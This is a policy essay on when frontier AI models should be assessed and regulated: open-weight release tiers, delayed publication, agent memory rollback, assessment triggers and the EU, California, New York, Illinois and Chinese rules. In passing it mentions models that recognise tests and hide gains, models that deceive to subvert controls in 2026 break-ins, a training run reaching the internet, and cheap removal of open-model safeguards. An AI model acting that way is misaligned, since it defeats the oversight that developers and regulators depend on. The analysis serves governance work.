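| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | below the strongest open-weight model | the standard safety assessment |
| L2 | at or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | analysis against the company's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a phased rollout, and approval by its ethics committee |
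| L3 | at or above the leading closed models | as for L2, with documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the red lines |

DeepSeek tests every candidate for open release without the filters it uses on its own service. This is the right starting point, because those filters aren't part of the weights. But removing the filters is a weaker test than retraining the model to be dangerous, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to. The distinction is useful for a hosted model, but once the weights are published, anyone can train the model to be inclined to deceive.

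The tiers depend on what other companies have released, so the standard can drift. Once somebody publishes a dangerous model, a slightly weaker one from DeepSeek falls into L1 and avoids the committee. If closed models become much more dangerous, a model just below them is still only L2. The red lines limit this drift for L2 and L3 because they mark a level of danger that doesn't depend on competitors. Applying them to L1 too would remove much of the problem.

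Outsiders would still find it hard to check the decisions. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek relies on expert judgement without fixed numerical limits and does not commit to publishing the full analysis of safety margins for its strongest models. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management, safety, legal, product and other teams. DeepSeek keeps its evaluators separate from the teams that manage releases and can invite outside experts, but the company judges itself. 刘 doubts that such voluntary promises will hold when they conflict with commercial interests.

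### Delay until hosted use has shown the risks

A developer could first offer the model as a hosted service, then publish the weights after a set period if nothing serious has happened. During that time it would see what people try to do with the model, including which requests it blocks now but couldn't block after publication. Customers could still use the model, so the delay would mostly affect people who can't send their data to a supplier or don't want to depend on one.

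Like any hosted trial, though, this mostly tests the model with its safeguards on. If the filters blocked 500 requests for help with weapons and nobody came to harm, the service was safe, but that doesn't show what the people who made those requests would have done with the weights. The developer should therefore use the delay to retrain the model as an attacker would, and count blocked attempts as evidence of demand for misuse.

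Casper and colleagues discuss ways to give users part of the model before publishing all of it. A developer can keep some of the weights on its own servers while users run the rest, but attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions, and constant data exchange between the two parts slows the model down. A form of encryption that lets people use a model without seeing its weights currently works only for models with tens of millions of weights, while gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion. For now, it is more practical to host the model or share its weights with a small vetted group, though shared weights could leak.

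A delay of a few months suits cybersecurity better than biology. The developer could end it early if someone else published an equally capable model, since holding back its own would then protect very little.

### A ban above a capability level

A law could ban publishing the weights of any model above a set level of dangerous capability, so that no developer it covers could argue that a rival would publish anyway. Zhang notes that government bodies in the UK and the United States recognise restrictions on open release as one of the strongest possible safeguards, but there is no clear procedure for deciding when to impose them.

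Such a ban would be much narrower than a ban on open models in general. In July 2026, Anthropic and Nvidia both opposed blanket bans, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). In November, Meyers (2026) asked in *Where the Weight Lies* whether anyone could implement a ban on open-weight models and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it relies on. A country without leading developers of its own may depend on open models, so it could reasonably see a ban by the United States or China as a loss of independence.

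The legislature would have to define the level by a test, and developers would have an incentive to score just below it. The legislature could require an independent body to run a retraining test and count results near the line as above it. This would sometimes block a harmless model, but the developer could still host it and apply again with better evidence.

A ban in one country would not stop people from downloading models published by foreign companies. The Manhattan Institute considers Chinese laboratories the global default for open-weight AI, so an American ban might barely change what attackers can get. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Restricting computing hardware could plausibly hinder attacks that need thousands of copies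 of a model running at once, but not a person who needs only one.

However, Chinese developers may not always publish everything. Meinhardt and Nong (2025) note in *Beyond DeepSeek* that government support has contributed substantially to China's open models and may not continue. DeepSeek has now accepted that it may have to withhold its strongest models, which makes a shared limit between the two countries somewhat more realistic. But its policy doesn't bind other Chinese companies, and Alibaba released a new open Qwen model the same week.

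The Manhattan Institute wants more American open releases. American laboratories are asking Congress for protection from antitrust law so they can cooperate on security threats. In return, the Institute would require them to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. It argues that the Chinese models people now use are much easier to manipulate than American ones.

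If an American release only matched the best Chinese open model, it would add little to what attackers can do and could give ordinary users a safer choice. But the Institute wants American models to beat the Chinese ones, and it admits that there may be only a narrow range of models strong enough to do so and safe enough to publish. A schedule would also pressure evaluators to approve a model in time. The plan would need to let a laboratory keep its antitrust protection when evaluators reject its model, because otherwise the laboratory would have a strong incentive to get a dangerous model approved.

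## Continual learning, persistent agents and the loss of clear stages

Published weights have one advantage for a safety reviewer. The file people download is the one the developer tested, whereas a model that stays on the developer's computers can change every week.

The decision points in a model's life rest on three assumptions, all of which have weakened: that training ends, that testers examine the finished model, and that people then use that same model. When all three hold, a review just before release covers most of what happens afterwards.

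### How much of this already happens

Developers routinely train several versions from one base model. OpenAI changed GPT-4o while keeping its name, and when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it kept the base model for further training. Training therefore ends only for a particular version. Staff may also start using a snapshot before that version's training ends, as Anthropic's staff did with Mythos.

Continual learning means that a model keeps learning after its main training, ideally without losing what it already knows. A slow form is already in use. For example, the GPT-4o update that made the model flattering had learned from users' ratings, in one batch and under the developer's control. In the fast form, the weights would change while the model worked, so the model serving customers on Tuesday would differ from the one tested on Monday. The fast form still seems to be mainly a research topic,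 and there is little public evidence that any frontier developer sells such a model.

Agents can change without any new training, because software can store notes and instructions outside the weights and show them to the model in later sessions. Developers can already install packages for this, such as Mem0 and Zep. Qin and Lu (2026), in *Memory of Memory*, describe the cycle in three steps, which in words are:

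context = what the software reads from memory for this task

action = the model's response to the task and the context

new memory = old memory, updated with what happened

A pre-release test examines the model in the second step. If testers start with an empty memory and a customer's agent then saves 20 notes a day, after six months the agent will be acting on about 3,600 notes that no tester has seen.

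### Rolling back an agent with a memory

If a developer withdraws a faulty version of a model and restores the earlier one, the restored model will still read the notes the faulty version wrote. Agents in AISI's July exercise similarly used what earlier agents had left behind.

Qin and Lu tested whether an agent's memory can recover from a wrong entry. In each of 140 cases, the memory first received the location of a household object, then a false report that the object had moved. A message then withdrew the false report without repeating the original location, so the agent could answer correctly only if the original location was still in its memory. In one version of the test the correction came immediately, and in the other after 32 unrelated updates.

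| How the memory works | Recovered, immediate correction | Recovered, after 32 other updates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| keeps the old entry and records what replaced it | 100% | 100% |
| deletes the old entry | 0% | 0% |
| keeps every message and searches them when asked | 97.9% | 92.0% |
| Graphiti, the software behind Zep, which marks the old entry as invalid | 0% | 0% |

The percentages cover only cases in which the memory had accepted the false report. Graphiti accepted only 16 false reports in the later-correction test, so its last figure is based on little data.

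The first two rows are almost inevitable, since a memory can't return something it has deleted. Graphiti's result is more informative because it kept the original location in every case but had no operation for making an invalid entry valid again. A customer who asks only whether an agent "keeps its history" could therefore buy a memory that nobody can roll back.

The test used a small model and simple sentences, and the weights never changed. Ordinary conversation is harder. On 78 questions about facts that people had revised in long chat histories, a memory that recorded current values as they arrived got 52.6% right with the same small model, while searching the old messages got 69.2%. Much of the gap came from updates that people mentioned in passing, which the software failed to record. The 100% applies to corrections that the software records.

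The test also checked single facts, but agents build on what they remember. In one of Qin and Lu's examples, a client's budget changes from $30,000 to $50,000 and the user later withdraws the change. Restoring the $30,000 figure doesn't correct a project plan that the agent wrote in the meantime, unless the plan's entry records which budget it used. It also doesn't cancel an order the agent has already placed.

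Restoring a complete old copy of the memory avoids tracing these connections, but it also discards good entries. Suppose a faulty model writes 100 notes and three are wrong. Restoring the copy from before the fault removes those three but also the 97 good ones. Removing only the bad notes requires knowing which model version wrote each note, what the note relied on and which later notes used it. Developers could record this with little effort as the agent works, but it would be hard to reconstruct afterwards.

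Keeping old entries has a drawback for privacy. If someone asks an agent to forget their address, marking the entry as out of date does not fulfill the request. The software needs a reversible operation for correcting entries and a separate, permanent one for erasing personal data.

### Why one assessment goes out of date

Kwon and Casper examined enacted and proposed frontier AI rules in the United States and the EU, and found that they mostly suit products with stable versions. Customers who build on a hosted model want it to stay the same, which gives its developer a reason to release distinct versions. The developer doesn't have this reason when it uses a model internally, and its staff can split one assessed model into variants that then develop separately.

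In their example, a company assesses a model in January and changes it daily throughout February, adding training, tools and new kinds of work. By March the model's abilities may be substantially different, but if each change counts as minor under the company's own criteria, the company has nothing to disclose until the next quarterly summary. Internal deployment may also have no identifiable start date, because staff came to rely on the experiment gradually.

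Kwon and Casper argue from legal texts and hypothetical cases, so they show that this could happen but not how often it does. However, the number of possible configurations of a model doubles with each change that staff can switch on or off independently. Ten such changes give 2^10 = 1,024 configurations, and a single assessment covers one of them.

### The EU's rule for modified models

In the EU, whether a changed model counts as a new one depends on who changed it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) start a model's life at the large pre-training run and treat everything its own developer does to it afterwards as part of the same model. The developer still has to keep the documentation up to date and, for the most advanced models, assess and reduce serious risks throughout the model's life. *Guidelines on the Scope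 of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the final text with the draft, notes that the final text explicitly exempts the original developer from the compute test for new models.

That test applies to other companies that modify the model. They take on a developer's duties only if they significantly change the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original training computation. Computation is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of data, so a company would reach this threshold by training the model on about a third as much data as its developer did.

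The European Commission published the guidelines in July 2025, and its *General FAQ* still gave the one-third figure in April 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

The threshold is very high for large models. A third of a model trained with 10^26 operations is about 3.3 × 10^25, more than three times the 10^25 at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A company could use 10^25 operations to modify the model and stay well below the threshold. If the company could neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the guidelines would set the threshold at a third of 10^25 instead, and the same modification would use about three times that amount.

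Computation is also a poor measure of how much a modification matters. Stripping an open model's safeguards may cost tens of dollars and use far less than a third of the original training computation. The Commission calls the one-third figure indicative, so it could still find that a modification below it had significantly changed the risk, but it would have to notice the modification first. It concedes that few modifications may currently meet the criterion.

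The rule is different for finished products. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, a company whose changes make an AI system high-risk may become its new provider, with a provider's duties. The report adds that agents and general-purpose systems are hard cases because their intended purpose may be unclear. An office assistant that starts sorting job applications could become high-risk without anyone editing its code.

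### Replacing stages with triggers

If a model has no clear stages, a rule can require a new assessment after a set amount of change or time. In its first safety policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) and every three months to catch other improvements, according to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. In 2024 it lengthened the three-month interval to six months. *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports* notes that the policy has provided for risk reports every three to six months since February 2026.

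The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the AI Act, gives developers a longer list of possible triggers for lighter tests, including time, training computation, user access, the computation used in answering and the tools a model can use. Developers choose and justify their own trigger points.

The example below follows an invented model for eight months to compare four triggers for a full assessment. The triggers, all measured from January, are extra training equal to a third of the original computation, a gain of 10 percentage points on a test of a dangerous ability, any new permission, and the passage of six months. Each row shows which trigger, if any, fires for the first time.

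| Month | What changes | Extra training since January | Test score | Trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | full assessment | 0% | 40% | |
| February | training on the company's code | 12% | 44% | none |
| March | more computing time for each answer | 12% | 48% | none |
| April | the agent keeps notes in a folder it could already use | 12% | 51% | ability |
| May | permission to start training runs alone | 12% | 51% | permission |
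| June | a round of RL | 24% | 56% | none |
| July | nothing | 24% | 56% | time |
| August | another round of RL | 36% | 60% | computation |

**Computation** is the easiest to measure, but here it fires last, four months after ability. It does not register the changes in March, April and May because none of them involves training. If the developer judged each round separately, it would never fire, because each round is only 12% and the EU guidelines set the criterion at one-third. The section that sets this criterion has no rule for adding up a series of modifications.

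**Ability** is closest to what matters. But it also fails if the developer compares each version with the one before, because no single step exceeds five points. Small steps are hard even to detect. If a model solves about half of n independent tasks, the standard error of the difference between two versions is roughly:

√(0.5/n)

A four-point gain is two standard errors only if each version attempts about 1,250 tasks, while a ten-point gain needs about 200 tasks per version. Comparing each version with the last fully assessed one therefore catches gradual change with less testing. Kwon and Casper add that companies might train their models to do well on the assessments, and a model that recognises tests could also hide a gain.

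A trigger based on **permission** fires in May, when the model's score hasn't changed but a mistake could do far more damage. It misses the notes in April because the agent already had access to the folder. Staff can also split a large grant of access into small ones by letting the model view the computing cluster, then prepare training runs, then submit them for automatic approval. Requiring a full assessment for every new permission would overwhelm the reviewers, so the rule would need to be limited to a short list of serious ones, which should include lasting memory.

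A fixed schedule of assessments does not depend on anyone's judgement of what counts as a change. But if a dangerous change is equally likely on any day, a six-month interval leaves it unexamined for three months on average. At Anthropic's recent pace, assessments six months apart could miss a whole generation of models.

Kwon and Casper also consider requiring a model to meet the rules once the total computation used to run it passes a set limit. This is hard to evade, but it treats a million harmless summaries the same as a million attempts to break into a computer.

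Using all four triggers together, and restarting the count after each full assessment, would lead to new assessments in April and May. No trigger would be met in June, July or August, because the model gains only nine points and 24% more training after May. If the model became dangerous at a score of 58%, it would reach that score in August without triggering an assessment. A rule therefore also needs a fixed limit that doesn't change after each assessment.

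The EU code's recital on the precautionary principle suggests extrapolating from the current rate of development to act before the model reaches the limit. The score rises by about three points a month between January and June, so a reviewer in June could expect it to pass 58% within a month and ask for an assessment before the next round of training.

All this requires a record of every change. Kwon and Casper suggest that companies keep logs of modifications, tests and incidents that an auditor can check, though the regulator would need staff who can interpret them. An auditor could then add up the small changes without relying on the company's view of each one.

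While reviewers assess a changed model, people can keep using the version that passed the last assessment. If a model's weights changed continually, the developer would have to create such a version by freezing a copy at intervals, testing it and letting customers use only that copy. What the model learned from use would reach customers a few weeks late, but the developer would again have a fixed model to test and restore. For agents with memory, testers also need to try the frozen model with the kind of full memory it will have after months of work.

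## The stage at which enacted laws impose duties

Enacted laws use simpler triggers than that example. A duty usually begins when training passes a set amount of computation, the developer's revenue passes a set sum, or the developer offers the model to others.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer (the "provider" in the Act) must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or of learning that the model will meet it. Companies book computing time in advance, so they usually know before training starts that a model will pass the threshold. The run of 100,000 chips in the earlier example would pass it on the third day. If the developer could wait until then to start the two-week period, its notice might not arrive until day 17 of a 90-day run.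 The Commission learns from the notice that a large model is coming, but it has no power to refuse the run.

Most of the Act's duties for models apply once a model is "placed on the market", meaning made available in the EU for the first time in the course of business. Every provider must then keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Providers of models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the documentation duties, but only if the models pose no systemic risk. A frontier developer that publishes its weights therefore has the same duties as one that hosts its model.

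The voluntary code of practice applies earlier. Its signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life and to go ahead with development only if they judge the risks acceptable. This comes close to a duty to stop a training run, but Kwon and Casper point out that signatories define acceptable risk themselves.

The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a model's weights are public, the Commission can order the provider to take them down, but a recall won't reach copies that others have already downloaded.

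### Does the Act cover internal use?

The AI Act does not clearly state whether it applies to a model that only its developer uses. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) sets out the arguments on both sides.

The case for coverage starts with Article 2(1), which defines the Act's scope. The Act applies to providers that put an AI system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". An AI system is a model plus the software that lets it do things, so a research assistant for staff in Dublin would seem to qualify. Article 2(1) also covers foreign providers if people in the EU use their system's output. A company that ran a research agent only in California could come under the Act by sending the agent's results to its researchers in Paris.

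The Act is less clear about models than about systems. Article 2(1) mentions general-purpose models only when a provider places them on the market, and the Act's definition excludes models used for research or prototyping before then. But Recital 97, an introductory passage that guides interpretation, treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Staff need tools and permissions around a model to get much work out of it, so most serious internal use would count as placing the model on the market.

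The companies' best argument may be an exception in the same recital. The duties do not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. It is debatable whether writing code for the next model is "essential" to a product, but a company whose model writes more than 80% of its merged code, as Anthropic's did in May 2026, would find it hard to argue that this work is not essential.

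Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts models and systems that a company builds and uses for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A general-purpose model that also drafts contracts doesn't qualify, but a model trained only to do AI research might. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products but defines neither. Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which limits scientific research to work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, a small model trained to deceive so that researchers can study deception would be exempt, but an agent that finds ways to use chips more efficiently in training would not.

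Pistillo concedes that the analogy is weak on scale, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and still pure science. The EU's data protection law also describes scientific research broadly enough to include privately funded technological development, which would help the companies.

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service. Pistillo reads this exclusion as ending when internal use begins, so it would not exempt use by staff. It may still exempt much of training, though he finds it unclear whether it covers planning, pre-training and RL or only some of them.

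Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a covered model has duties that cover the model's training, but later events may decide whether the model is covered. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before release. On Pistillo's reading, the Act probably applied if OpenAI's staff in the EU had already used the model inside a working system. If nobody had, its training may have fallen outside the Act.

Pistillo's strongest argument is that if the Act left out internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them, it would exempt a company's most capable internal systems while still covering its weaker ones. His reading is therefore the more sensible one, though no court has tested it. Even if he is right, the Commission would learn fairly little about purely internal models. Kwon and Casper note that the code requires a detailed report on a model only when the provider places it on the market. For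 an internal model, regulators would mainly see a general description of the company's procedures and reports of serious incidents.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and the state's attorney general enforces it, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to train past that threshold. It is a "large" frontier developer if its group also earned more than $500 million in the previous year.

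A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and it must follow that framework. A risk is catastrophic if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from one incident. The definition excludes information that people can already get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot use the exclusion to justify a dangerous release by pointing to an earlier AI model. This avoids some of the drift that marginal-risk arguments can cause.

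The most specific duty applies at release. Before or at the same time as deploying a new or substantially modified model, the developer must publish a transparency report. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Deploying a model means making it available to others for use, modification or copying, so either hosting a model or publishing its weights triggers the same reporting duty.

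Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. Their frameworks must also cover how they review the risks when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The law doesn't define "extensively", so developers can choose how to measure it when they write their frameworks. If only 40 of a company's 4,000 employees use a new model, but those 40 write all the company's training code, the use is not extensive by headcount but is very extensive by how much the next model depends on it.

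OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both the company's framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the EU code. It covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally "and in some cases internally". It covers internal deployments only for the risk that a model gets around oversight, and it does not specify which internal deployments it includes.

OpenAI's rule that a Critical model needs safeguards during development is in its Preparedness Framework, which is separate from the framework it publishes under SB 53. The law penalises a company for breaking the framework it publishes under the law, so the stricter promises in the Preparedness Framework probably fall outside that penalty. A materially false statement about how OpenAI manages catastrophic risk would still break the law, wherever OpenAI made it.

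SB 53's incident-reporting rule also leaves out a lot. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of the weights and loss of control count only if they result in death or bodily injury. If a foreign state stole a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would apparently not have to report it under this rule.

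Lawyers could also argue either way about whether the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a reportable incident. To count, it would have to involve a model using deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The law's whistleblower chapter uses a wider definition, which also covers theft of weights if it damages property. An employee responsible for managing the risk may therefore be protected for warning about an incident that the company does not have to report.

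The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that has just reached the $500 million threshold. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller company that published a frontier model's weights without a transparency report would break the law but not face this penalty.

### New York and Illinois

According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendment replaced that text with a version much closer to California's law.

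The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, is stricter than SB 53 in a few ways. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours. A large developer that wants a different schedule for its internal-use summaries needs the agreement of a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

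RAISE also has a rule that applies before training. No large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without filing a current disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. This resembles a licence, but the statement lists only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and includes no information about the model. The developer must renew it every two years. The law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York.

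Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify as large developers if that is later (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law also sets rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and neither California nor New York requires independent audits.

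The rest of SB 315 mostly follows the other two states' laws. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the developer's framework must cover risks from internal use. Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, lists the same 72-hour deadline and maximum penalties as in New York's law, along with a disclosure statement and a start date of 1 January 2027.

The audit is the most useful addition because it lets an outsider compare a company's account of its internal use with its records. But auditors check a developer's compliance once a year, whatever stage its models have reached. Between two audits, a company could train a model, use it to build another, and retire it.

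In 2025 California's legislators also considered two bills about who should do such checking. SB 813, as introduced, would have let private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers a defence against some injury lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state. Neither became law that year. They would have improved the supply of people and organisations to do the checks, but would not have settled when in a model's life the checks happen.

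### China and the US federal government

China's main rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in China. They exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities, who can order it to suspend the service. The Measures also regulate training data, but they place those duties on the provider of the public service.

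The United States has no comparable federal statute. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies would police themselves. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

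The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which two senators introduced on the day Newsom signed SB 53, would go much further. Kwon and Casper explain that it would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and weights, and would prohibit companies that did not comply from deploying their models. But "deploy" covers only access outside the developer's custody, so the prohibition would not affect a model used only by the developer's staff. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers have passed it. A later federal law could also weaken the state laws, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Amodei's call for a federal floor is partly a response to that possibility.

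### Duties and powers by stage

In the table, "report" means a duty to inform an authority or the public, "assess" means a duty to evaluate risk, and "stop" means an authority's power to halt or reverse the step.

| Law | Before training | During training | Internal use | Hosted release | Publishing the weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, with its code | report | report, assess (if the Act covers the model) | report, assess (disputed) | report, assess, stop | report, assess, stop |
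| California SB 53 | nothing | report | report, assess | report, assess | report, assess |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | report | report | report, assess | report, assess | report, assess |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | report | report | report, assess | report, assess | report, assess |
| China's Interim Measures | nothing | nothing | nothing | report, assess, stop | nothing, until someone offers the model as a public service |

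Duties are concentrated at release. All five laws require an assessment for a hosted release, and only the EU's might also require one during training. Two of the laws let an authority stop a release, but none clearly lets an authority stop a training run. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within hours, but that order did not rest on any of these laws, and the model was already on sale.

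The table also overstates how well the laws cover the early stages. The reports before training range from the EU's notice about a particular model to New York's list of owners and addresses. During training, the three American laws require little beyond incident reports, and their definitions may not cover the whole run. In California and New York, a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. The example run would reach that figure on day 29, so it is unclear whether an incident on day 10 would involve a frontier model.

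All three states impose duties on internal use, though these work mainly through confidential summaries that the company writes. The strongest may be the duty to follow a published framework. If a company promised in its framework to halt training at a certain level of ability, the attorney general could penalise it for continuing. But the company could first remove the promise, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days. The risk of a penalty makes a company less likely to include such a promise in its framework and more likely to put it in a separate policy.

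### Is release the right place?

The defence of these laws is that a model starts to affect the public at release, which is also when evidence about it exists. Release is also easy to identify, because it is public and has a date. Before then, researchers can experiment without asking permission.

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) would have imposed duties earlier, requiring developers to write a safety protocol and be able to shut a model down fully before they began training it. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* recounts that critics called the bill's mandates heavy-handed and that Newsom vetoed it a year before the legislature passed SB 53. He objected that it imposed strict standards on large models whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings.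 That objection favours rules that apply at release, because before then there is usually no setting of use to judge.

The break-ins of 2026 weaken the first half of this defence, because they happened during tests rather than customer use, yet they affected the public. Release exposes far more people, so it still deserves heavy duties.

The argument about evidence is better, because a forecast is a poor basis for refusing a training run. But SB 1047's shutdown rule did not depend on a forecast, since an inspector can test a stop button before a model exists. OpenAI's training run that reached the internet in September 2026 did not stop automatically. A shutdown rule might not have kept the run off the internet, but it would probably have led the company to test its automatic stop sooner.

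Kwon and Casper criticize legislators for copying assumptions from product regulation: that development ends before deployment starts, that risk comes from outside users, and that duties should begin when a product enters the market. A check at market entry works tolerably well for a kettle and suits many hosted models, because the company can recall them.

All three American laws let a developer publish its transparency report at the same moment as the model, whether it hosts the model or publishes the weights. This timing suits published weights badly. Readers who find a serious problem in the report can still press the developer to withdraw a hosted model, but nobody can reverse the publication of weights. The laws also do little about theft, the main irreversible loss before release. They make developers describe how they protect unreleased weights, but California and New York define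 reportable incidents to exclude thefts that injure nobody.

The criticism is too broad if it covers all product law. Drug regulators supervise trials long before sale, and REACH requires companies to register chemicals according to how much they make or import, so a manufacturer can owe a duty before selling anything. The EU similarly requires notice when a model's training compute reaches 10^25 operations. Legislators had precedents for earlier duties, and in New York and California they considered stricter rules and then dropped them.
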